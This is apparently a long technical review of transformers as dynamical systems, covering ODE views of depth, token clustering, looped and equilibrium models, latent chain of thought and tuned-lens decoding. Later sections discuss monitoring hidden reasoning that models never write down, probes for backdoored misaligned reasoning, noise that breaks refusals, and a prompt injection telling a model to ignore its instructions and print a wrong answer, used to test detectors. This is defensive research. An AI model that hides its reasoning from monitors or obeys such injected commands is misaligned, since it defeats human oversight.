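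These theorems are compatible with Cohen and colleagues' measurements. A network that starts as an ODE can remain one, but ordinary training does not seem to turn other networks into ODEs.

Sander and colleagues added the step size 1/L to ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, without reducing its accuracy on the ImageNet photographs, which was 77.9% with the factor and 77.8% without it. They then tried to train the network without storing activations, by recovering each earlier state from the later one. This failed on a stretch of 23 layers, where the steps were still too coarse. It worked when they trained a shallower network with identical weights within each stage, copied those weights into stages of 100 layers, and continued training with each layer's weights free to change separately. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.1%. This success is limited evidence for an ODE, because the states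 can be recovered whenever the updates are small, even if the weights don't vary smoothly across layers.

None of these networks has attention, and a published language model has a fixed depth, so we cannot take its L to infinity. We can still check whether its steps are small. If a layer is a small Euler step, its Jacobian is close to the identity matrix, so it should stretch any difference between its inputs by a factor close to one. In the six-layer Pythia model that Farid followed through training, the average layer stretched differences about tenfold in its most sensitive direction by the end. This model moved away from an ODE during training, though one small model cannot show whether transformers in general do.

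### Tokens as interacting particles

Attention adds something that the image networks lack: the velocity of each token depends on where the other tokens are. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens as particles that interact, as molecules or planets do, with depth as the time. In their model, token i has a vector x_i of length 1 and moves according to

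dx_i/dt = P_i [ (1/Z_i) Σ_j exp(β⟨Qx_i, Kx_j⟩) V x_j ]

The matrices Q and K determine how much token i attends to token j, and V determines what token i receives from token j. Dividing by Z_i, the sum of the exponentials, makes the attention weights add up to one. The number β controls how sharply attention concentrates on the best matches. P_i removes the part of the update that points along x_i, which keeps the vector at length 1, so all tokens stay on the unit sphere. This constraint stands in for layer normalisation, the rescaling of vectors inside a transformer.

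In the simplest case, Q, K and V are all the identity matrix, and each token moves toward a weighted average of all the tokens. If the tokens all start in the same hemisphere, they gather at one point. The other tokens are all at least as close to the hemisphere's pole as the farthest token is, so they can only pull that token closer to the pole. It stops moving only when all the tokens are at the same point. If V is minus the identity, the tokens repel each other.

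Geshkovski and colleagues' clustering theorem also covers a broader range of matrices, and in the simplest cases the tokens gather at a single point. The theorem assumes attention alone, fixed weights, and continuous, infinite depth.

On a circle, the equation becomes a variant of the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to describe metronomes that fall into step on a movable board. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) extends methods developed for that model, which corresponds to two dimensions and β = 0, to spheres of higher dimension. It also replaces the individual tokens with a continuous density, as if the prompt were infinitely long.

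The time tokens take to gather depends heavily on β. For two tokens separated by an angle θ, with identity matrices, the angle shrinks at the rate 2w sin θ, where w is each token's attention weight on the other. If the tokens start at right angles and β = 0, then w is one half and the angle initially shrinks at one radian per unit of depth. If β = 10, each token attends almost entirely to itself, w is initially about 0.00005, and the angle takes about 175 units of depth to shrink by one degree. Even at one unit per layer, that is more layers than the language models in use have.

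With many tokens and a large β, nearby tokens quickly gather into several clusters, which then hardly move. Geshkovski and colleagues later showed that such clusters can last for an exponentially long time before they merge. Farid concludes that a network of finite depth remains in this transient state through all its layers. The theorem's limit, where all tokens meet at a single point, is then irrelevant to the network, but the intermediate clusters might be relevant.

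### Does clustering survive in a real transformer?

Feed-forward layers (the MLPs) apply the same function to every token, so two tokens at the same point receive the same update and stay together. Two tokens that are close but not at the same point can separate if the function increases the distance between them. A feed-forward layer can therefore stop a cluster from forming, but it cannot split one that has collapsed to a single point.

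The argument about the farthest token still holds if Q and K change from layer to layer, as long as every token keeps some attention on the others. But it requires V to be the identity. Trained value matrices are far from the identity, and when they also vary with depth, the pull on a token can point in any direction.

Farid's comparison of GPT-2 with and without training helps to separate these factors. The untrained model, with random weights, also had feed-forward layers and different weights at every layer, yet its tokens aligned, so neither feature is enough to prevent alignment. The trained values of the weights must be what prevents it. However, his measure, the length of the average direction, also rises if every layer adds the same vector to all tokens, even without any attraction between them. It also cannot distinguish one loose cloud from several tight clusters, so it does not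 test for the long-lived groups that theory predicts at limited depth.

Training is likely to work against full collapse, because a language model predicts the next token at every position of a text, and if all positions ended at the same point, it would make the same prediction everywhere. Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) make this objection to the theory in *Neural ODE Transformers* and attribute the problem to the assumption that all depths share the same weights.

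### Transformers built to be continuous

Tong and colleagues studied the question in a transformer that is an ODE by construction. Researchers who describe GPT-2 as an ODE have only twelve functions, one per layer, and must invent what lies between them. In Tong and colleagues' model, a small auxiliary network takes the depth t, which can be any number in an interval, and produces all the attention and feed-forward weights for that depth. The velocity is therefore defined throughout the interval, so a developer can choose the number of steps and meaningfully compare the results of different step sizes.

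Their models predict text about as well as ordinary transformers. The table gives the perplexity on held-out web text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Size | Ordinary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-small | 22.60 | 22.06 |
| GPT-medium | 17.85 | 17.67 |
| GPT-large | 15.64 | 15.43 |
| Llama-1B | 10.17 | 9.68 |

These small advantages deserve some caution. At the size of GPT-large, the continuous model outperformed the ordinary one only after the researchers changed an optimiser setting. With the standard setting, which suited the ordinary model better, the continuous model scored 15.89 and did worse. The two models have the same depth and width, but probably not the same number of learned parameters. The auxiliary network describes each depth with a list of numbers and maps that list linearly to the weights. The best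 results at this size required a list of about 144 numbers, which means about 144 parameters for each position in a weight matrix. GPT-large needs only 36 per position, one for each layer.

The comparison with shared weights is much clearer. On Wikipedia text, a small transformer that used the same weights at every depth had a perplexity of 36.27, compared with 22.84 for the continuous model and 22.87 for the ordinary one. The autonomous case, on which most theorems about clustering rest, gives a considerably worse language model here. (Transformers designed to repeat one block are a separate matter.)

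Because the weights vary continuously, Tong and colleagues could follow the eigenvalues of the weight matrices through depth. In ordinary transformers, these eigenvalues showed no clear pattern. The eigenvalues of the matrices that determine where each token attends spread out toward the last layers, so attention becomes sharper there. The matrices that carry information between tokens had many positive eigenvalues near the output, which correspond to attraction in the particle model. The trained network therefore contains the force that produces clusters, but that force is concentrated in the last layers, where little depth remains for it to act.

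Tong and colleagues simulated 40 tokens in three dimensions, with attention alone and random matrices, to test how such a pattern affects clustering. The tokens formed clusters when the matrices stayed constant. When the size of the matrices grew in proportion to depth, clusters only began to form, and with faster growth they tended not to form at all. The researchers conclude that the learned weights prevent clustering.

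The result would be stronger if the simulation had held the total force fixed. All versions reach the same maximum size, so those that grow late are weak for most of the run. When the value matrix grows as the fourth power of depth, its total strength over all depths is a fifth of that in the constant case, so the tokens may not have had enough time to gather. The simulation also uses none of the trained weights, so whether tokens cluster inside the trained model remains open.

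They also used Lyapunov exponents to look for the earlier words that a prediction is sensitive to. The complete state is too large for this (1,000 tokens with 768 numbers each make 768,000 coordinates), so they followed one pair of tokens at a time. In one example the next word was "its", and the method highlighted the name of the band that "its" refers to. Following pairs separately leaves out any influence that travels through a third token, which is a serious omission in a network where information commonly passes through several tokens.

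A continuous model should still work when the number of steps changes. Tong and colleagues trained one with 18 steps, then fine-tuned it on different text with 9, 12, 18 or 24. When fine-tuning changed few parameters, the versions with 12 or more steps did better than an ordinary transformer that had 24 layers throughout. This flexibility is useful, but fine-tuning could have corrected errors caused by the new step size, so the experiment does not clearly show whether the model follows a curve.

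Jemley (2026) tested this directly in *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics*, a single-author preprint. He replaced the middle two layers of a six-layer transformer with an ODE block and trained it with four Euler steps. He then solved the same equation with a precise adaptive solver, without retraining, and the two trajectories differed by 0.068%. Jemley considers this proof that the model learned a truly continuous motion rather than adapting to its four steps.

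The 0.068% error is hard to interpret without the identity baseline, meaning the error from leaving the state unchanged. Jemley multiplies the block's velocity by a learned factor α, which ended at 0.065, and does not report how far the block moves the state. If it moves the state by 1%, the error is about 7% of the motion. A small α also makes the solvers almost certain to agree. With four steps, Euler's error as a share of the distance moved is roughly α/8, or 0.8% here, times the size of the velocity function's Jacobian. A block that moves the state further would be a more demanding test.

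The block is also simpler than the layers it replaces. Its velocity depends on the state and a control signal but not on depth, so it is an autonomous system, and it has no attention, so tokens do not interact within it. The model has about 30 million parameters. Its loss after 500 training steps was 6.45, a perplexity of about 630, so it had barely begun to learn the language.

Jemley trained the block to use the control signal to complete "The movie was" with either "good" or "bad". The model then gave "good" a probability of 98% with the positive signal and "bad" 88% with the negative one. Without a signal, "good" already had 91%, so only the negative result required much steering. The adaptive solver needed 20 evaluations of the network for negative signals and 14 for positive ones, which suggests that the path toward "bad" bends more. One prompt and two possible words are not enough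 to tell whether this difference reflects sentiment or just that the negative signal had to override the more probable word.

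## A transformer that repeats one block

Jemley's continuous block applied one rule at every step, but it had no attention. A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth transformer, repeats a block of complete transformer layers, attention included. Its input layers (the "prelude", P) turn the prompt x into vectors e. The core block R then updates a state s as often as the user wants, with the same weights each time, and the output layers (the "coda", C) turn the last state into a prediction p:

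e = P(x)

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s(r))

The state contains one vector for each token, and r is the number of repetitions. Fixing the prompt fixes e, and R is the same at every repetition, so the core is an autonomous system. We can also run it for as long as we like and see whether the state settles. Terms such as fixed point and orbit therefore have their ordinary meaning here.

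The core usually contains several layers with different weights, so the system is autonomous only if each time step is a full repetition of the core. Suppose the core has two layers. The first halves the state and the second adds 1, so a state of 2 becomes 1 and then 2 again. The state 2 is therefore a fixed point of the core, even though the state alternates between 1 and 2 from layer to layer. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that if the state is at a fixed point of the core, the state after each layer inside it also returns to the same place at every repetition.

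### Why the prompt goes in at every repetition

Some looped models give the core the prompt only once, as its starting state, while others supply it again at every repetition. A toy core of the second kind has the rule s → s + 0.5(e − s), where s is the state and e represents the prompt. The state converges to e from any starting point, so the prompt alone determines the result. If the rule is instead s → 0.5s and the prompt enters only as the starting state, the state converges to 0 for every prompt.

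If a looped network receives the input only at the start, its fixed points are the same for every input, and the input can only affect which one the network reaches. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves that such networks have only countably many fixed points and that these cannot depend strongly on the input. If the network instead receives the input at every repetition and has suitable normalisation, its fixed points can attract nearby states and vary smoothly with the input.

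Blayney and colleagues found a similar difference in practice. Among untrained 12-layer models, none was stable without the repeated input, and most were stable with it. They also ran four trained models for 128 repetitions. Three receive the prompt at every repetition, and their states quickly converged. The fourth, Ouro, receives it only once, and its state kept drifting.

### A model trained with a random number of repetitions

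*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn-0125, the best-known looped language model. It has 3.5 billion parameters, with two layers in the prelude, four in the core and two in the coda. When the core repeats 32 times, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The core starts from random noise and receives the prompt's vectors at every repetition.

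During training, the researchers drew the number of repetitions at random for each small batch of text. The average was 32, but most draws were smaller and a few were much larger. The model therefore had to make usable predictions at many depths. To save memory, the researchers computed gradients through only the last eight repetitions. The training objective did not require the state to reach a fixed point.

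Two earlier attempts failed. In the first, all token vectors became nearly identical, much like the collapse that the clustering theorem describes for attention with fixed weights. In the second, the core learned to ignore its incoming state, so 32 repetitions predicted text no better than one. The third attempt, which used a different arrangement of normalisation layers and a lower learning rate, worked.

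The table shows the finished model's percent accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. ARC-Easy and SciQ contain science questions, and MMLU covers many academic subjects. Guessing would score 25% on each.

| Repetitions | ARC-Easy | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 47.1 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 84.8 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 66.1 | 91.5 | 24.9 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 93.6 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 93.5 | 31.4 |

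Most of the improvement on the science questions came within eight repetitions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved none with one repetition and 35% to 42% with 32 repetitions, depending on how strictly the researchers graded the answer format. They also trained a twin that passes through the core only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the twin solved about 2% of these problems and the looped model about 10%, although the looped model used far more computation per token.

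The model was allowed to write out its steps on the mathematics problems, so its scores do not show that the repetitions can replace written reasoning. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that when the model has to give the answer alone, its accuracy stays flat as the number of repetitions grows.

### Tokens that converge, circle or slide

Geiping and colleagues ran the core for 128 repetitions, treated the last state as an approximate end point, and measured each earlier state's distance from it. Many tokens converged, at speeds that depended on the context, and the key words of a question converged especially slowly. Other tokens, such as the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, went into an orbit. A few "sliders" kept drifting in one direction. The same patterns appeared when the core was restarted from different noise. The researchers suggest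 that orbits might help with arithmetic and that sliders might count repetitions, but did not test either idea.

Geiping and colleagues plotted orbits for selected tokens. Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test set and found that 0.02% failed to converge in Huginn. The share rose to 0.14% when they used the long system prompt from Geiping and colleagues' plots. It rounded to zero in a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped model.

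The criterion for convergence is loose enough to include small orbits. A token counted as converged if at least 90% of its states had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the last one, so a state that keeps circling within 18 degrees of its final direction qualifies. Large orbits are therefore rare, but small ones may be undercounted. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them.

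They also tested whether stability matters for performance. They trained several versions of a small looped model, Parcae, in which a factor ρ sets how much of the old state carries over to the next repetition. Training used at most 16 repetitions. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 repetitions. With ρ = 0.25, the state and the quality of predictions stayed steady up to 128. Since little else differed between the versions, this is good evidence that a stable loop can safely run for longer than it did in training, but not that the extra repetitions improve the answer.

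### Solving for the fixed point directly

If only the end point matters, there may be no need to follow the path. Bai, Kolter and Koltun built a network on this idea in *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019). Its output is the state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x)

where f is the block and x the input. A numerical solver looks for the state at which f(z, x) − z is zero, and the answer does not depend on which solver the user picks. For the toy core, the condition is 0.5(e − z) = 0, so z* = e without any repetitions.

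Training doesn't require the path either. Differentiating the equation with respect to the weights θ gives

∂z*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ

where I is the identity matrix and J the Jacobian of f with respect to the state, at the fixed point. If the state is a single number and J = 0.5, the first factor is 2. A small change in the weights pushes the state at every repetition, and half of each push survives to the next, so the total effect is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The computer has to store only the final state and the input, so memory use does not grow with depth.

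A solver generally needs f to be stable to find the fixed point reliably. It can also find a fixed point that repels nearby states, which applying f repeatedly would never reach. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that a deep equilibrium model needed more and more solver iterations as training went on. The paper's "Attractor Models" first propose a state and then solve for the fixed point from there. During training, the proposals moved so close to the fixed point that the solver soon needed only the minimum number of iterations. An Attractor Model with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples, solved 91.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles.

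### Settling on a wrong answer

Convergence does not show that the network has found the right answer. For example, the rule s → s + 0.5(s − s³) has attractors at 1 and −1. A state that starts at 0.1 settles at 1, and one that starts at −0.1 settles at −1, equally fast. If 1 is the right answer, we cannot tell that the second state is wrong from the way it settles.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found this in the hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), a small network that applies one module repeatedly to a puzzle. HRM solved 55% of the same kind of Sudoku. When it failed, its state either wandered without settling or converged to a fixed point that was not the solution. They interpret these false attractors as local optima of a measure that counts conflicts between the filled-in numbers, which means that the grid is wrong but similar grids have no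 fewer conflicts. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls such states "spurious fixed points".

On single puzzles, HRM's error usually stayed flat for a long time and then suddenly dropped to zero, or never did. Averaging over all puzzles hides this pattern, because the average error decreased smoothly with each repetition, as if the model were reasoning gradually. Ren and Liu conclude that the model is guessing at fixed points. "Guessing" is an interpretation, but the single-puzzle curves do show that most runs did not steadily refine the answer.

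HRM could also overwrite a correct answer. On puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it kept a stable solution about 75% of the time. In the other cases, it either overwrote a correct grid or never found one. Its training method replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with I, which assumes a fixed point at the solution, but the training puzzles were all hard, so it had little training in staying there. When Ren and Liu added partly solved puzzles to the training data, HRM stopped drifting away from correct solutions, and its accuracy on the hard test rose to 59.9%. They reached 96.9% by also running several attempts per puzzle, with altered inputs and differently trained versions of the model.

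Huginn's results also suggest that convergence is not a reliable sign of a correct answer. Without a system prompt, it solves about a third of the GSM8K problems, while 99.98% of the tokens in that test set converge. A monitor that accepted an answer whenever the state had converged would accept almost every answer, including wrong ones.

A settled state is also different from a settled prediction. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) observed this in eight models with up to 3.5 billion parameters in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. They called a state settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first ones. Only 10% to 19% of tokens had settled states in the smaller standard version of Ouro, but more than three quarters of generated tokens in the Ouro models already had their final top prediction after the first repetition. Huginn's states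 almost always settled, but its top prediction changed about one and a half times per token along the way.

Additional repetitions could reduce accuracy. Ouro-1.4B was trained with four repetitions, and its accuracy at predicting the next token of mathematics prompts peaked at 60.5% but was 58.0% after six repetitions. The models also did not noticeably use more computation on harder problems. The share of settled tokens changed by less than three percentage points between the easiest and hardest levels of a mathematics benchmark.

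Olszowiec and colleagues also added noise to the state at the start of the loop. The noise barely affected models that receive the prompt at every repetition, even when it was fifty times as large as the state. Models that receive the prompt only once misread requests and no longer reliably refused harmful ones when the noise was twice as large as the state, and they produced broken or unrelated text when it was four times as large. The comparison favors the first group because its state starts as random noise anyway, so the added noise destroys no information about the prompt. In the second group, it damages the only copy of the prompt. Adding noise to e would be a fairer test of the first group.

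### Latent chain of thought as a dynamical system

A model can also reason in vectors without a looped core. COCONUT trains an ordinary transformer to feed its last hidden state at one position back in as the input at the next, in place of a word. After several of these "latent" steps, the model writes its answer. CODI, a related method, trains a model to reason this way by having it imitate a version of itself that writes out its steps.

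In July 2026, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, a workshop paper, analysed both methods as dynamical systems. They used GPT-2 small models that take six latent steps and ran them on the 8,792 problems of GSM8K. The six vectors z₁ to z₆ form a trajectory. The researchers measured the length of each step, the angle between consecutive steps and the total length of the path. They also computed a substitute for the Lyapunov exponent,

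λ(t) = ln( ‖z(t+1) − z(t)‖ / ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖ )

which is positive when steps get longer and negative when they get shorter.

CODI's values were negative throughout, while COCONUT's had a sharp positive peak at the third step. Duraipandian and colleagues describe CODI as a "stable attractor" and COCONUT as an "unstable expanding system" that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Training with SIM-CoT, which ties each latent step to a written one, removed COCONUT's peak and made CODI's steps shrink more.

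The substitute compares consecutive steps of one trajectory, whereas a Lyapunov exponent compares neighbouring trajectories, so the two can have opposite signs. In the toy network whose layers pull toward 2, then 5, then −1, the trajectory from 0 takes steps of length 1, 2 and 2. The first value of λ(t) is therefore ln 2, or 0.69, which would count as divergence, although neighbouring trajectories converge with a Lyapunov exponent of −0.69 per layer. The same mismatch could occur in these models because each latent step also attends to the question and all earlier steps, so z(t) is only part of the full state.

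Six steps are also very few for claims about attractors. In the standard CODI model, the steps hardly shrank and mostly reversed direction from one to the next. This fits movement back and forth between two regions at least as well as convergence to a point. The researchers also fitted a linear map to the steps to find the main patterns of motion, but a matrix can reproduce five transitions between vectors of 768 numbers almost perfectly whatever the dynamics.

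The evidence on correctness is weak and partly contradictory. Duraipandian and colleagues caution that shrinking steps do not imply a correct solution, and right and wrong trajectories largely overlap in their plots. In their discussion they associate correct answers in CODI with shorter paths, but in their appendix they report slightly longer paths for correct answers with both methods. Adding noise to the input, a test that does compare neighbouring trajectories, gave more promising evidence. In the SIM-CoT versions, the trajectories of wrong answers moved further from their undisturbed course than those of right answers at the two lower noise levels.

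### Reading the intermediate repetitions

Every repetition in a looped model ends at the same point in the network, so the model's own output layers can decode the state there. Lu, Yang and colleagues tried this on Huginn in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), the source of the Huginn result in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*. They decoded the state after each layer of the core, using either the output head alone or the whole coda. If the model worked through a problem step by step, tokens for intermediate results should become probable before the final answer does. They found little evidence of this order. What they could read also varied with the layer and the decoder, which *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) treats as a warning that readability depends partly on the decoding method. Huginn may therefore compute intermediate results in a form that these two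 decoders miss.

Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes on Huginn's state to pick the right answer to ARC-Easy questions. The probes' accuracy rose sharply over about the first ten repetitions and then levelled off. Information about the answer therefore becomes easier to read from the state over those early repetitions, but a probe for the final answer cannot show the steps that led to it.

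It also matters which repetition is measured, because measurements taken after convergence cannot distinguish models that perform differently on longer inputs. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) notes that once a state has reached its fixed point, every later repetition looks the same, whatever computation led there. The paper tested 64 small looped transformers that all had perfect accuracy on inputs like those in training. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, and from 10% to 95% even among models that differed only in their random seed.

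Results for latent chain of thought are somewhat better. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites one study that decoded some of the intermediate calculations in COCONUT and CODI, and another in which probes detected misaligned reasoning in a model with a planted backdoor, even when the output looked harmless. Duraipandian and colleagues describe Liang and Pan's *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), in which CODI retrieved the intermediate facts in some multi-step tasks but took shortcuts on longer chains.

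These limits matter because many proposals for overseeing AI systems rely on reading a model's written reasoning. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that such monitoring misses reasoning the model never writes down. Blayney and colleagues warn that moving computation from text into hidden states makes it harder to interpret and control, and they call for more research before anyone deploys such systems at scale. A monitor that reads the hidden states instead would have to do so before they converge. There is some time for this in Huginn, which takes 8 to 11 repetitions until 90% of its generated tokens have their final top prediction, but less in Ouro, where most of that process is over after the first repetition.

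## Reading the prediction at every layer

Training an ordinary transformer only ensures that its output layer can decode the last state, so using that layer to decode intermediate states is riskier than in a looped transformer. Researchers do it anyway, to see what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. This gives each input a second trajectory, with a next-token probability distribution at each layer instead of an activation vector.

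The idea behind reading the prediction at every layer is iterative refinement, the view that a transformer forms a provisional prediction early and each layer corrects it a little. The decoded distributions should then approach the final one step by step. But if the layers do different jobs in sequence, the early states may not contain a prediction at all, and decoding them could be misleading.

### The logit lens

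The simplest decoder is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the output layer directly to an intermediate state h:

LogitLens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, W is the output matrix, which gives each vocabulary token a score (a "logit"), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The final state equals h plus the updates from the remaining layers, so using the lens is equivalent to setting those updates to zero.

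On GPT-2, the decoded distributions moved fairly steadily toward the final prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed worse results on other models. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In the paper's GPT-Neo-2.7B example, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21.

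The logit lens can misread a middle layer for two reasons. First, the later layers may add roughly the same vector to every state. The output layer then relies on that vector, but the lens leaves it out. Second, the coordinates of the state change with depth. Suppose a state has two entries, and the output layer uses the first as the score for "yes" and the second as the score for "no". A middle layer stores the scores in the opposite order, as (1, 3), and a later layer swaps them to (3, 1), so the model predicts "yes" with a probability of 88%. Applied to the middle state, the logit lens gives "no" with a probability of 88%, even though the state contains the right information.

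Real models change their coordinates more gradually. Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the states vary together, at each layer of Pythia-12B. The further apart two layers were, the less their matrices resembled each other. The researchers could see this pattern only after removing a few entries with extremely high variance, which first appeared at layer 4.

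### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems by giving each layer l a learned matrix A and a learned vector b:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A_l h + b_l)

The matrix translates the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the vector stands in for what the remaining layers add on average. In the two-word example, a matrix that swaps the entries is enough. The model's own weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only A and b to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

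KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p is the model's final distribution, q is the lens's, and the sum runs over all tokens v. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and the misread middle state above has a divergence of 2.2 bits. The target is the model's final prediction and not the word that really came next, so the lens gains nothing by learning more about language than the model has.

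Belrose and colleagues trained these lenses on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia models and on GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest. Training takes 250 steps, or about 66 million tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every comparison, and it removed most of the logit lens's systematic bias toward certain tokens. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average distribution differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the average distributions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits.

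A lens trained on the base model LLaMA-13B also worked on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Its KL divergence on general text was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than a Vicuna-trained lens's, and the two did not differ significantly on conversations. This shows only that fine-tuning left the information about the next token in roughly the same place, and a direction that a safety monitor relies on could still have moved.

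A lens might match the model's predictions by using parts of the state that the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the model's state and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model, though directions with almost no effect on the lens still had a small effect on the model's prediction. In a second test, on Pythia-160M, they replaced the ten most influential directions with values from another text and checked whether both predictions changed in the same way. The changes agreed more in later layers, and more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

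### Using the trajectory to flag unusual inputs

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether prediction trajectories can reveal a prompt injection, which is text meant to override a model's instructions. They gave Pythia-12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added command to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log probability of every answer option at every layer. They then fitted standard outlier detectors to the trajectories of normal prompts only.

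The table gives the results for one of the two detectors as AUROC, the probability that the detector rates an attacked prompt as more unusual than a normal one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives a baseline that uses a single middle-layer state instead of the trajectory and measures how far that state is from the states of normal prompts.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Single middle layer |
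|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, MNLI, QNLI, QQP and SST-2 | 1.00 on each | 0.61 to 1.00 | 1.00 on each |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The single-layer baseline also achieved the perfect scores, and it beat the tuned lens on two of the other four tasks and lost on one, so following the prediction through depth added little. The attack may also have been easy to detect. Its wording never changed except for the answer it demanded, and it directly affected the quantities the detector reads, because a model that obeys the message gives the wrong option a high probability. On BoolQ, MNLI and QNLI the attack pushed accuracy to zero, which the last entries of the trajectory should show without the earlier layers. This is an early result on one open model, and it does not show how the method would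 handle an attack whose effect appears only later in the text.

### Gradual refinement or separate stages?

The success of the tuned lens is consistent with iterative refinement but doesn't prove it, since a good translator could find traces of the answer in states that the model uses for something else. A more direct test is whether each layer's update reduces the prediction error. If a layer adds a small vector f to the state, the loss changes by approximately f · g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the state. If the layers refine the prediction, this dot product should be negative. In Pythia-6.9B, Belrose and colleagues found that it was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer, but the cosine similarity between f and g never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. That is still far more than chance would produce in a space with millions of dimensions, but most of each update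 points in directions that do not immediately improve the prediction.

Deleting layers is another way to test whether every layer makes a small correction. If so, the model should still work without any one of them, and Pythia-6.9B did, except when it lost the first layer. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, except when the changes were at the ends of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia.

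In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting. To see what this implies, take two layers that add f and g. In the normal order, the result is

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

If g gives nearly the same output whether or not f has acted first, the combined output is close to h + f(h) + g(h), where the order makes no difference. So if a network tolerates swapping neighbouring layers, that is evidence that those layers depend little on each other's output, but it doesn't show that they are all refining the same prediction.

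Lad and colleagues propose four stages. The first layers combine fragments of words into whole words and names. The next layers build features of the text, the third group turns these into candidate predictions, and the last layers sharpen the result. As evidence, they found that early layers attend more to the five preceding tokens, and that MLP units that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak about 85% of the way through. Units that suppress tokens dominate at the end. The researchers call the evidence tentative and the boundaries fuzzy, and their averages over many tokens may hide different patterns for particular kinds of token.

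The midpoint also stands out in a much larger model. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the later layers' updates changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers above it and hardly any on later tokens, but it affected the prediction at the current token as much as skipping an early layer did. Predictions decoded with the logit lens also began to approach the final prediction at about the midpoint. This suggests that the first half builds material that later computation needs, and that refinement happens mainly in the second half. The researchers used only ten mathematics problems for these tests, but they repeated the main tests on other Llama and Qwen models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports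 a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences, although the division is less clear in one of them, ESM3.

A further experiment gives causal evidence of two phases within a single task. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) had Pythia-6.9B answer a question with the options A to D, but replaced the state at the answer position with one from a question about sentiment. The model still answered with a letter when the replacement was made in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was made in a later one. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens had shown all the valid options reaching the top ranks, so the lens correctly predicted the effect of an intervention. The close match in depth is stronger evidence than the switch itself, which is inevitable at some depth because no layers remain to overwrite a state inserted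 just before the output.

Gupta and colleagues describe this process as "guess, then refine". At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions, and later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions. But a lens that can extract nothing from a state minimises its loss by predicting common words. The early readings therefore show that little usable information is available yet, not that the model has made a guess. The researchers did rule out a simpler bias, that the lens favours the most common token because it gets more training updates for it. They trained a lens with a thousand times fewer updates for that token, and it still dominated the early layers' predictions.

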